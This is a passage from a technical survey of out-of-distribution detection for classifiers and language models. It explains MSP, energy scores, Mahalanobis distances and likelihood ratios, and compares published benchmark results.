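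The two distances have different scales, so GNOME standardises each one, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on held-out ID text, and takes the average:

GNOME distance = ½ × [ (d_pre − μ_pre) / σ_pre + (d_ft − μ_ft) / σ_ft ]

A text that is 3 standard deviations from normal before fine-tuning and 0.5 after it gets a distance of 1.75.

The next table shows the percentage of OOD texts that each method missed when it accepted 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues call this FAR95, a name that Arora and colleagues use for the opposite measure. The first two columns of results are averages calculated from their scores for individual datasets.

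| Method | Background shift, sentiment | Background shift, toxicity | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.9 | 93.0 | 56.9 |
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 36.0 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Distance before fine-tuning | 0.8 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Distance after fine-tuning | 69.5 | 92.4 | 33.9 |
| GNOME | 4.1 | 69.6 | 36.1 |

On sentiment and on new classes, MSP and perplexity behaved much as they had in 2021. But on toxicity, where the two datasets contain tweets and Wikipedia comments, perplexity missed slightly more of the OOD text than MSP did. Perplexity's advantage on background shifts is therefore less general than the twelve earlier pairs suggest. Perhaps online comments vary so much in wording that the perplexities of the two sets overlap.

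GNOME had the best average over all eight benchmarks, missing 36.5% of OOD texts. Averaging the fine-tuned distances from two separately trained models missed 56.1%, so using two models doesn't explain GNOME's result. GNOME's average miss rate for background shifts was 36.9%, but it was near-perfect on film reviews and missed most of the unfamiliar comments. On each kind of shift, it did slightly worse than the better of its two distances, so it is useful mainly when the kind of shift isn't known in advance.

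### Larger models

Larger models have had mixed effects. Arora and colleagues repeated the IMDb-to-Yelp test with models about three times the size. MSP's AUROC rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, while perplexity's fell from 77.9% to 75.5%. They speculate that the larger classifier had learned some background features. On the news categories, both scores hardly changed. Chen and colleagues found that GNOME got worse with the large version of RoBERTa, missing 44.9% of OOD texts on average.

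There is evidence that the probability of a text is better at detecting new classes when it comes from a much larger language model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two sets of requests to digital assistants, and the AUROC was 96.0% on ROSTD and 82.1% on CLINC150. GPT-2's perplexity had averaged 61.0% on Chen and colleagues' four semantic shifts, which included both datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because the Llama score was the probability of the whole text, which, unlike perplexity, isn't adjusted for length. Larger models also don't always do better, since the 13-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on CLINC150.

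Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested MSP on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. These models write their answer as text, so the researchers calculated MSP from the probability of the first token of each label. Without fine-tuning, MSP was unreliable. With newsgroup posts as ID data, the AUROC was 44.1% for the smallest model and 61.6% for the largest, partly because the models often didn't produce the label names.

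After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 95.9% on the newsgroup posts. On banking requests with half of the request types held out as OOD, it reached 93.6%, compared with 67.0% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. This is a large improvement on semantic shifts. With SST-2 as ID data, the AUROC was 94.7%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 66.2% that RoBERTa-base scored on IMDb in 2021, because Liu and colleagues left IMDb out of this test as another sentiment dataset. They used OOD texts such as factual questions and newsgroup posts, which are much easier for MSP to flag than a film review that the classifier can label correctly.

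## The energy score, from image classifiers to text

MSP depends only on the differences between a classifier's logits. Logits of (10, 8, 0) and (4, 2, −6) both give an MSP of 0.88, although every logit in the first set is higher by 6. If high logits mean that an input contains features the classifier learned in training, MSP discards that evidence, while the energy score keeps it. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score for image classifiers in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, and text researchers soon adopted it.

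### The formula and its link to probability

For a classifier with logits f_k(x), one for each class k:

E(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp( f_k(x) / T )

T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much the largest logit dominates the sum. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000, found that larger ones made detection worse, and settled on T = 1. With T = 1, the two sets of logits above have energies of −10.1 and −4.1. An input with higher energy counts as more unusual, so the second input looks less familiar.

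The name comes from physics, where systems are more likely to be in low-energy states. An energy-based model uses the same rule to assign probabilities to inputs (with T = 1):

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(−E) over every possible input. Nobody can calculate it for all possible photographs or reviews, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't change how they rank. Without dividing by Z, exp(−E) is an unnormalised density.

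In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had already applied this idea to classifiers by treating exp(f_k) as the unnormalised joint probability of the input and label k. Summing over the labels gives exp(−E), the unnormalised probability of the input. Under this interpretation, the input with logits (10, 8, 0) is e⁶ (about 400) times as probable as the other.

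### Where energy and MSP disagree

The two scores have a simple relation when T = 1:

log MSP = f_max − log Σ_k exp(f_k) = f_max + E(x)

f_max is the largest logit. The sum is 10 − 10.13 for the first input and 4 − 4.13 for the second, so both come to −0.13. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs tend to have a higher f_max and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the useful signal. In their example, a classifier of everyday photographs had an MSP of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

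The scores also treat ambiguous inputs differently. Logits of (5, 5) give an MSP of 0.5 and an energy of −5.7, while (5, 0) gives 0.99 and −5.0. The first input therefore looks much more likely to be out-of-distribution under MSP, but slightly less likely under energy. Energy seems more accurate for a review that praises a blender and complains about the delivery, since such a review is ambiguous but ordinary.

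Which score works best depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares scores on three image models. MSP had the lowest FPR95 on one, energy on another, and the largest logit alone on the third.

### The results on images

Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on six sets of other images. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution.

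| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| House numbers | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

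The paper's main result is the 18.03-point fall in average FPR95. Average AUROC rose by only about one point, and on the house-number and texture datasets it fell even though FPR95 improved. On those two datasets, the energy score did better at the threshold used for FPR95 but worse over the whole range of thresholds.

On CIFAR-100, the energy score cut FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance did better, at 54.04%, but unlike the energy score, it had settings to tune.

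Energy's advantage also shrinks when the OOD images are close to the training classes. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) reports results for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On far OOD images, energy lowered FPR95 to 38.39%, from 51.45% with MSP. On near OOD images, energy was slightly worse than MSP, at 60.58% against 56.87%.

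### The arbitrary offset

The usual training loss for a classifier is minus the log-probability of the correct label y:

loss = −log p(y | x) = −f_y(x) − E(x)

Adding a number c to every logit raises f_y by c and lowers E by c, so the loss stays the same. Grathwohl and colleagues point out this freedom and use it by adding a second objective, absent from ordinary training, that fits the density of the inputs.

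An offset shared by all inputs would be harmless because it wouldn't change their order, but c can differ between inputs. A review classifier could add 100 to every logit whenever it received a tweet. Its labels, loss and MSP would stay the same, but tweets would have the lowest energy of all inputs.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a less contrived example. Suppose that the inputs are points on a line, in two equally common classes centred at μ = −2 and μ = 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two different formulas for the logits both give the ideal class probabilities:

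quadratic: f_k(x) = −½ (x − μ_k)²

linear: f_k(x) = μ_k x − ½ μ_k²

They differ by x²/2, which is the same for both classes and therefore has no effect on the probabilities. It has a large effect on the energy:

| Point | MSP | Energy, quadratic logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, halfway between the classes | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| x = 2, the centre of a class | 1.00 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
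| x = 6, far from both classes | 1.00 | 8.0 | −10.0 |

Almost no training points lie near x = 6. The quadratic logits correctly give x = 6 the highest energy of the three, because their energy matches the true density. The linear logits give it the lowest energy, so it looks the most familiar. The linear version is more realistic, because the last layer of a neural network is normally linear in the features below it.

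Yixuan Li co-wrote the original energy paper and both of these later critiques. Burapacheep and Li's remedy is to train the network so that its features and class vectors all have length 1. Under their assumptions about how the features are distributed, the energy then matches the log-density, apart from a constant. Their method reduced FPR95 on the far ImageNet sets to 15.27%, though it changes the training as well as the score.

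*TriScore* (2026) corrects a different offset, which arises because some classes tend to have large logits whatever the input. It subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before calculating the energy. This removes a fixed bias for each class but not an offset that varies between inputs.

### Why energy works at all

If the offset is free, it may seem odd that energy ever detects anything. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that training raises the correct label's logit, which dominates the sum, and so lowers the energy of familiar inputs. The loss doesn't require this, but the way networks learn makes it plausible. The gradient of the loss is p_k − 1 for the correct label's logit and p_k for each of the others, and these add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never pushes the final layer to raise all the logits together, and for any given features their average stays where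 the initial random weights put it. (This is only roughly true of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because it scales each weight's step separately.)

A classifier whose average logit hardly varies is unlikely to produce both (10, 8, 0) and (4, 2, −6), which have averages of 6 and 0. In such a classifier, energy adds to MSP a measure of how far the top logit stands above all the others, including those of classes that were never serious candidates. This may also be why high temperatures hurt detection. As T grows, the energy approaches a constant minus the average logit, which training does not adjust.

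None of this makes energy depend on the density of the inputs. In the example with two classes on a line, the linear logits have a constant average of −2, but their energy is still badly wrong at x = 6.

*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested the link to density by comparing an ordinary classifier's energy with that of models trained to estimate density. Three ways of training such models improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 36.4% to 62.9% on average. But most of the gain came from tabular data and artificial inputs. When the task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 from five other sets of photographs, the classifier averaged 55.8% and the density models averaged between 51.8% and 57.2%.

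One of their artificial tests shows how badly energy can fail. They gave the CIFAR-10 classifier house-number images with pixel values from 0 to 255, without the rescaling it expected. The result was 30.69%, which is the worst possible score (1 − ln 2) when there are equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The classifier apparently gave every one of these images a lower energy than every familiar photograph. Large inputs can produce large logits, which lower the energy and make an image appear familiar.

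A better density model can be a worse detector. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.91, while the density from Grathwohl and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.67. Energy is probably useful on photographs for some reason other than approximating their density.

### Training with outliers

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier with a collection of unrelated images as examples of OOD data. They added two penalties to the usual loss:

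ID images: max(0, E − m_in)²

outliers: max(0, m_out − E)²

The first term penalises ID images with an energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with an energy below m_out. The printed ranges for m_in and m_out appear to be swapped, since they would allow outliers a lower energy than ID images. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to give the same outliers more even class probabilities. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.55% and 58.10%. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

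The free offset now becomes an advantage, because the penalties can set the energy without disturbing the class probabilities. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an ideal classifier trained this way is equivalent to an ordinary classifier plus a detector trained to tell ID data from the outliers. If p is the probability that an input is ID, given equal amounts of both and m_in below m_out, the penalties are smallest when:

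E = p × m_in + (1 − p) × m_out

The resulting energy measures how much more an input resembles the ID data than the outliers used in training. If the outliers for a review classifier came from Wikipedia, the classifier would learn to separate reviews from encyclopaedia articles. A tweet doesn't closely resemble either, so its energy could fall on either side of the threshold.

### Energy on text classifiers

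The energy score is easy to apply to text because it needs only a fine-tuned classifier's logits. It became a standard baseline alongside MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, for example in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) and *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022). *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) includes all three but uses the Mahalanobis distance by default.

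The sign of the score varies between these papers, and *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) prints the energy formula without its minus sign or logarithm. If energy gives an AUROC far below 50%, the sign may therefore be reversed, which is worth checking before looking for other causes.

For a classifier with two labels, energy may add almost nothing to MSP. If the average logit is zero, the logits are a and −a, and with a taken as the larger:

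energy = −log( exp(a) + exp(−a) )

MSP = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−2a) )

As a increases, energy always falls and MSP always rises, so the two scores rank any set of texts by unusualness in the same order and have the same AUROC. Switching from MSP to energy should therefore barely change the AUROCs of the film-review classifier in the previous section, unless the average logit differs between the datasets.

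With three or more labels, two inputs can have the same MSP but different energies, even if their average logit is the same. Logits of (4, 2, −6) and (1.8, −0.9, −0.9) both average zero and give an MSP of 0.88, but their energies are −4.1 and −1.9. The classifier firmly rules out a label only in the first case. Energy can therefore help more in a system that sorts requests into dozens of types than in one that sorts reviews into positive and negative. A language-inference classifier, such as the BART model discussed later, usually has three labels and falls in between.

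However, more labels do not solve background shift. An ideal classifier's probabilities ignore style, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the offset to track it. An unfamiliar style could still change the energy by accident, but in either direction.

One way around this is to train a text classifier to model its inputs as well as label them. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) does this to improve calibration, training the classifier to contrast real text with text from a noise distribution. One version gets the energy from the classifier's logits, and another calculates it with a separate output.

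### When the classes are next tokens

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with a class for every token in its vocabulary. The energy formula still applies, but it gives a value at every position in the text, so researchers have to combine these values into a single score. These values also differ in meaning from a sentiment classifier's energy, because a language model's logits score possible continuations of the text rather than the evidence in a review for each label.

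The relation between energy and probability carries over. At position t, with x_t the token that actually appears there:

log p(x_t | earlier tokens) = logit of x_t + E_t

Perplexity averages the left-hand side, so any offset shared by the logits cancels out. Energy alone includes the offset and leaves out x_t, so a surprising token affects the score only once it becomes part of the context for later predictions.

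Energy is also an unreliable measure of uncertainty about the next token, because an uncertain prediction can have lower energy than a confident one. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If every logit is 10, the prediction is completely uncertain and the energy is −21.5. If one logit is 15 and the rest are 0, the model gives one token a probability of 97%, but the energy is higher, at −15.0. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) interprets low energy as a confident prediction, and uses token-level energy to guide the training of language-model agents. In the paper's tests, energy at the tokens where the agent acts correlated with variation in the agent's rewards (0.54), but energy over the whole response did not.

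"Energy" has other meanings in recent work. The score in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for instance, comes from a sparse autoencoder and is unrelated to the formula above.

### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, use energy to detect wrong answers. They calculate two scores at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a reply about the capital of Italy. Marginal energy is the usual formula applied to the vocabulary. Spilled energy compares values from two consecutive steps:

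1. the logit of the token "Rome" when the model generates it
2. the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits at the next step, which is minus the energy there

Both can be read as the unnormalised log-probability of the text up to and including "Rome", so Minut and colleagues argue that they should be equal. The spill is the difference between them. (Their definition gives it with both signs.)

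The offset is a problem for this argument too. Adding 5 to every logit at the second step changes the spill by 5 without changing any of the model's probabilities, so even a language model with perfect probabilities could have a large spill. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly enforce the equality. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact correspondence between next-token models and energy-based models of whole texts. But a correspondence between two families of functions doesn't determine the offset in an ordinary language model's raw logits, so the case for spilled energy has to rest on experiments.

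The table shows AUROC in percent for detecting wrong answers from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. "Highest" and "lowest" indicate which value the researchers used for answers with several tokens.

| Score | TriviaQA | Movies | Maths | IMDb | Winogrande | Mean of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the answer | 68.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 | 42.1 | 49.4 | 54.6 |
| Marginal energy, highest | 80.1 | 96.2 | 27.1 | 85.6 | 47.5 | 65.7 |
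| Marginal energy, lowest | 73.4 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 14.4 | 54.0 | 62.9 |
| Spilled energy, lowest | 87.1 | 89.3 | 65.6 | 47.7 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

Spilled energy had the best average, but it was close to chance on IMDb and Winogrande. Marginal energy was much less stable. On IMDb, the AUROCs of its two versions add up to exactly 100% for all six models in the paper. That would happen if each answer were a single token and the two versions used opposite ends of the scale to flag errors. If so, whether a high value indicates an error or a correct answer depends on the dataset.

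Minut and colleagues also compared spilled energy with probes that other researchers had trained on the model's internal activations to recognise wrong answers. The probes had an ID-OOD gap too. One trained on IMDb scored 96% on that dataset, but between 54% and 70% on the others. Spilled energy needs no training, and it usually did better than a probe trained on a different dataset. When the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, it did better than spilled energy on five of the nine datasets.

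These AUROCs can't be compared with those for OOD detection, because the positive class is wrong answers, not unfamiliar inputs. A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and make a mistake on one that was in its training data. The method also depends on finding the exact answer tokens first, because spilled energy is often high without an error at punctuation marks and at the start of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable.

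## Distance and likelihood scores from pretrained language models

MSP and the energy score are computed from a classifier's logits. A distance score instead compares a model's internal representation of a text with its representations of the ID texts, and a likelihood score uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. These two scores also work for models that write summaries or translations and have no short list of labels.

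### Mahalanobis distance

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Averaging over the tokens gives one list for the whole text, which we can picture as a point in space, so the ID texts form a cloud of points. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) measures how far a new point lies from the centre of this cloud, allowing for the cloud's shape:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

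Here μ is the average of the ID points, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.)

Suppose a representation has only two features. Among ID texts, the features have means of 5 and 3, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation of 0.8, so a text that is high on one is usually high on the other. Text A is at (6, 4) and text B is at (6, 2).

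1. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B.
2. For two such features a and b with correlation r, the formula becomes (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).
3. The result is (1 − 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 1.1 for A and (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10 for B.

Points A and B are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but B does not follow the cloud's usual pattern. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), half the MD equals the negative log-density plus a constant, so the density at A is about 85 times the density at B.

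### Relative distance and nearest neighbours

Real representations have hundreds of features, which can hide a small shift. If the cloud is Gaussian and has 512 features, the MD of an ordinary text averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A text that is four standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in all the others has an MD only about 16 higher, or half a standard deviation, which is easy to miss.

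*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) for such cases:

RMD(x) = MD from the ID texts − MD from a broad background collection

If the ID texts and the background have the same average and spread in some direction, that direction adds the same amount to both distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose two articles are both at distance 30 from BBC news, but the first is 40 from general web text and the second is 15. Subtracting the web-text distance from the BBC distance gives relative distances of −10 and 15, so only the second article looks out-of-distribution. The paper reports AUROC gains of up to 15%, with the largest on genetic sequences.

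A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text to its k-th closest ID text. It doesn't assume that the ID texts form a Gaussian cloud, which helps when they form separate clumps. If the clumps are at −5 and 5 on a line, a text at 0 is at the average and has an MD of zero, although its nearest neighbour is 5 away.

### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested these scores on PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries, and on an English-to-French translation model. Each model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, so the researchers could calculate distances for either part. They used web text as the background.

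The table gives the AUROC in percent for summarisation, with BBC articles as ID data. News from other publishers is near OOD, and the Reddit stories and chat dialogues are far OOD.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Energy, averaged over the summary | 46.0 | 59.2 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
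| MD of the article | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| RMD of the article | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| MD of the summary | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| RMD of the summary | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The background helped most where the shift was small, raising the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles by almost 18 points when the researchers used the article's representation.

Perplexity did worse than chance on those articles. Here it measures how improbable the model's own summary is, given the article, rather than how improbable the input is, as in the earlier film-review experiments. A model chooses words that it assigns a high probability, so a poor summary can have low perplexity. For some CNN articles, PEGASUS wrote only "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be easy to predict whatever the article is about.

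Perplexity's poor results in translation may be specific to the model. In Ren and colleagues' study, its AUROC was 34.3% for computing texts and 35.9% for subtitles. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the same type on the same data, and perplexity reached 91.3% on both. Some of the difference might be due to training length, which was 100,000 steps in *AP-OOD* and 2 million in the earlier study. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. That is plausible, but it can't explain why perplexity failed on the same task in the earlier study.

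### Does distance track the quality of translations?

Ren and colleagues also measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1. Translations of held-out ID sentences averaged 0.674. The AUROCs are again percentages, and the relative distance is for the English input.

| OOD text | RMD AUROC | Perplexity AUROC | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 38.9 | 39.2 | 0.781 |
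| News from 2014 | 79.8 | 57.0 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, test set | 86.3 | 49.4 | 0.671 |
| News discussions, development set | 86.6 | 49.6 | 0.664 |
| Medical | 84.0 | 36.3 | 0.643 |
| Computing | 95.9 | 34.3 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 94.3 | 63.3 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 96.9 | 35.9 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 95.7 | 65.7 | 0.491 |

No score detected the legal texts as out-of-distribution (OOD), but arguably they should not have been labelled OOD just because they came from another collection. The model translated them better than its in-distribution data, and they shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than the held-out sentences did (48.8% against 45.4%).

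Across the nine datasets, the rank correlation between a dataset's AUROC and how badly the model translated it is 0.87 for the relative distance and 0.10 for perplexity. Detection scores track performance much better here than perplexity did on film reviews. One likely reason is that this model learned only from translation data, whereas RoBERTa's pretraining had already prepared it for many kinds of review. Translation quality may also differ partly because some texts are harder to translate, since the Koran would probably be hard for any translation model.

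Distance is better than perplexity at identifying a badly translated dataset, but it is much less useful for finding the bad translations within one, where perplexity does better. On the held-out ID sentences, the Kendall correlation with translation quality was 0.147 for distance and 0.309 for perplexity. (Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of texts and −1 when they disagree on every pair.) On the Koran, the correlation was −0.071 for distance and 0.222 for perplexity.

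### Declining to answer

In selective generation, a system shows its output only when it predicts the output will be good. Ren and colleagues ranked all the texts by a score, removed the worst-ranked fraction, and measured the average quality of the rest.

One method combines perplexity and distance by adding their percentile ranks. A text at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 110, while a text at the 60th and 30th scores 90, so the system declines the first text before the second.

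For summaries, paid raters also rated 100 examples from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each score and quality. Distances are computed from the summary for summarisation and from the input for translation.

| Score | Summaries, ID only | Summaries, all datasets | Translations, ID only | Translations, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
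| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Perplexity and relative distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Classifier of ID and web text | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.144 | 0.202 |

The last row shows results for a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell representations of ID text from those of web text. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles best, with an AUROC of 98.9% using the summary, but on all the summaries together it predicted quality less well than perplexity or distance did. It gave near and far OOD articles similar scores, while the relative distance gave near OOD articles scores between those of BBC articles and far OOD ones.

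That middle position is useful because the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were nearly as good as those of BBC articles. Raters gave them an average of 3.1, compared with 3.5 for the BBC, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. Rejecting every article detected as OOD would throw away many usable summaries. With the combined score, the system could reject about 30% of the texts before losing many CNN, Daily Mail or BBC summaries.

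### Detection without fine-tuning

GNOME's results showed that fine-tuning can remove information that helps with background shifts. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested RoBERTa without any fine-tuning. They still needed ID texts to calculate the covariance and, using the labels, an average for each class. A text's score was its MD from the nearest class average.

The table compares this detector before and after ten rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. FPR95 here is the percentage of OOD texts wrongly accepted as ID.

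| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, original | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, original | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film-review extracts | 100.0 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE inference examples | 100.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | HuffPost news | 100.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDb film reviews | 99.0 | 96.1 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
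| IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film-review extracts | 99.6 | 89.3 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| HuffPost categories | other HuffPost categories | 55.0 | 87.7 | 93.9 | 46.7 |

Uppaal and colleagues classify the first four pairs as semantic shifts because the OOD texts have different labels. But those texts also come from different domains, so the results don't show that the model can detect a change of meaning alone. The last pair tests this more directly. On that pair, the original model was barely better than chance, and fine-tuning raised its AUROC by almost 33 points. The nearest-neighbour score started higher, at 81.6% with the original model, and rose to 92.5% with fine-tuning.

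The geometry of the representations explains the reversal. Before fine-tuning, the average representations of different newsgroup topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, measured from the origin, so all the posts formed one tight cluster. Text from other domains fell outside it, but posts on a new topic would probably fall inside. Fine-tuning increased the angle between topics to about 90 degrees. Posts on a new topic can then land between the clusters, where they are easier to detect. Text from other domains also ends up between the clusters, and is harder to detect there than when it was far from all the posts.

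Before fine-tuning, the model classified only 5% of the posts correctly, about what guessing among 20 topics would give. One round of fine-tuning raised accuracy to 79%, with an AUROC of 96.1% for RTE. After ten rounds, accuracy was higher, at 86%, but the AUROC was lower, at 94.5%. A system could avoid this trade-off by using the original model for detection and a fine-tuned copy for classification.

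Mahalanobis distance also outperformed scores based on logits. After ten rounds, the AUROC for RTE was 83.3% with MSP and 85.3% with energy, both about ten points lower than with Mahalanobis distance.

### Likelihood ratios

As noted earlier, a perfect detector would divide a text's density among OOD inputs by its density among ID inputs. A language model fine-tuned on ID text can estimate the second density, but nobody knows what OOD text will arrive. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, whose results for plain likelihood appeared earlier, use the base model, the same model before fine-tuning, to fill the gap:

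S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio of the base model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's likelihood suggests that a text is OOD. The base model can approximate the distribution of OOD inputs because it has trained on a vast range of human writing, and most unfamiliar inputs are human writing of some kind. Using the fine-tuned likelihood alone amounts to assuming that all strings of characters are equally probable among OOD inputs. This is a poor description of what people type because almost all such strings are gibberish.

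Suppose fine-tuning on legal documents raises the average probability per token from 0.1 to 0.2 for a contract and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.08 for a recipe. If each text is 20 tokens long, the ratio of the pretrained model's likelihood to the fine-tuned model's is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, for the contract and 1.25²⁰, or about 87, for the recipe. Extra length moves each ratio further from 1, whereas plain likelihood falls with length for both texts, making both look more unusual.

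The relative Mahalanobis distance is also the logarithm of a ratio of densities, up to a scale factor and a constant. It subtracts one distance from another, and each distance is a Gaussian log-density multiplied by −2, plus a constant.

The next table shows the AUROC in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For spam, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it only on ordinary messages.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
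|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film-review extracts | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDb film reviews | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| SNIPS requests | two other kinds of request | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| CLINC150 requests | requests outside its 150 types | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Enron emails | spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Text messages | spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The base model is a poor stand-in for a model of out-of-distribution text when the task is detecting spam text messages. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so both the base model and the fine-tuned model assign their messages low probability, and dividing one probability by the other removes a useful signal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second copy fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC rose to 100.0%, but this method requires examples of spam.

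A detector that used both the Mahalanobis distance and the request labels reached 98.2% on CLINC150. The labels probably help by providing information about the fine differences among the 150 known types.

Short questions are harder to detect as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths, on a mix of maths problems and general yes-or-no questions. The likelihood ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 13.0%, far below chance. Calculating the ratio for MetaMath's answer given the question raised the AUROC to 75.1%. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and answered 30. This behaviour made the general questions easier to detect, although MetaMath didn't decline to answer or express doubt.

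The best version of the ratio varied from model to model. On the same yes-or-no questions, a model fine-tuned on law had an AUROC of 13.1% with the ratio for the answer given the question and 88.8% with the ratio for the answer alone. With MetaMath and this set of maths problems, the ratio for the answer given the question did better on all three OOD datasets, although the paper describes the answer-only ratio as consistently the best. The answer-only ratio's AUROC never fell below 50%, which made it the safer choice.

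### What near-perfect scores establish

An AUROC of 100% for newsgroup posts against film-review extracts shows that the model's representations or probabilities contain enough information to tell the two apart. This is useful for catching text sent to the wrong system, but the two sources differ in so many ways that almost any reasonable score might separate them.

Length alone may be nearly enough to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution text, since reversing the sign of plain likelihood would raise its AUROC from 0.8% to 99.2%. Vocabulary is another easy way to tell them apart, as Arora and colleagues' word-count oracle showed.

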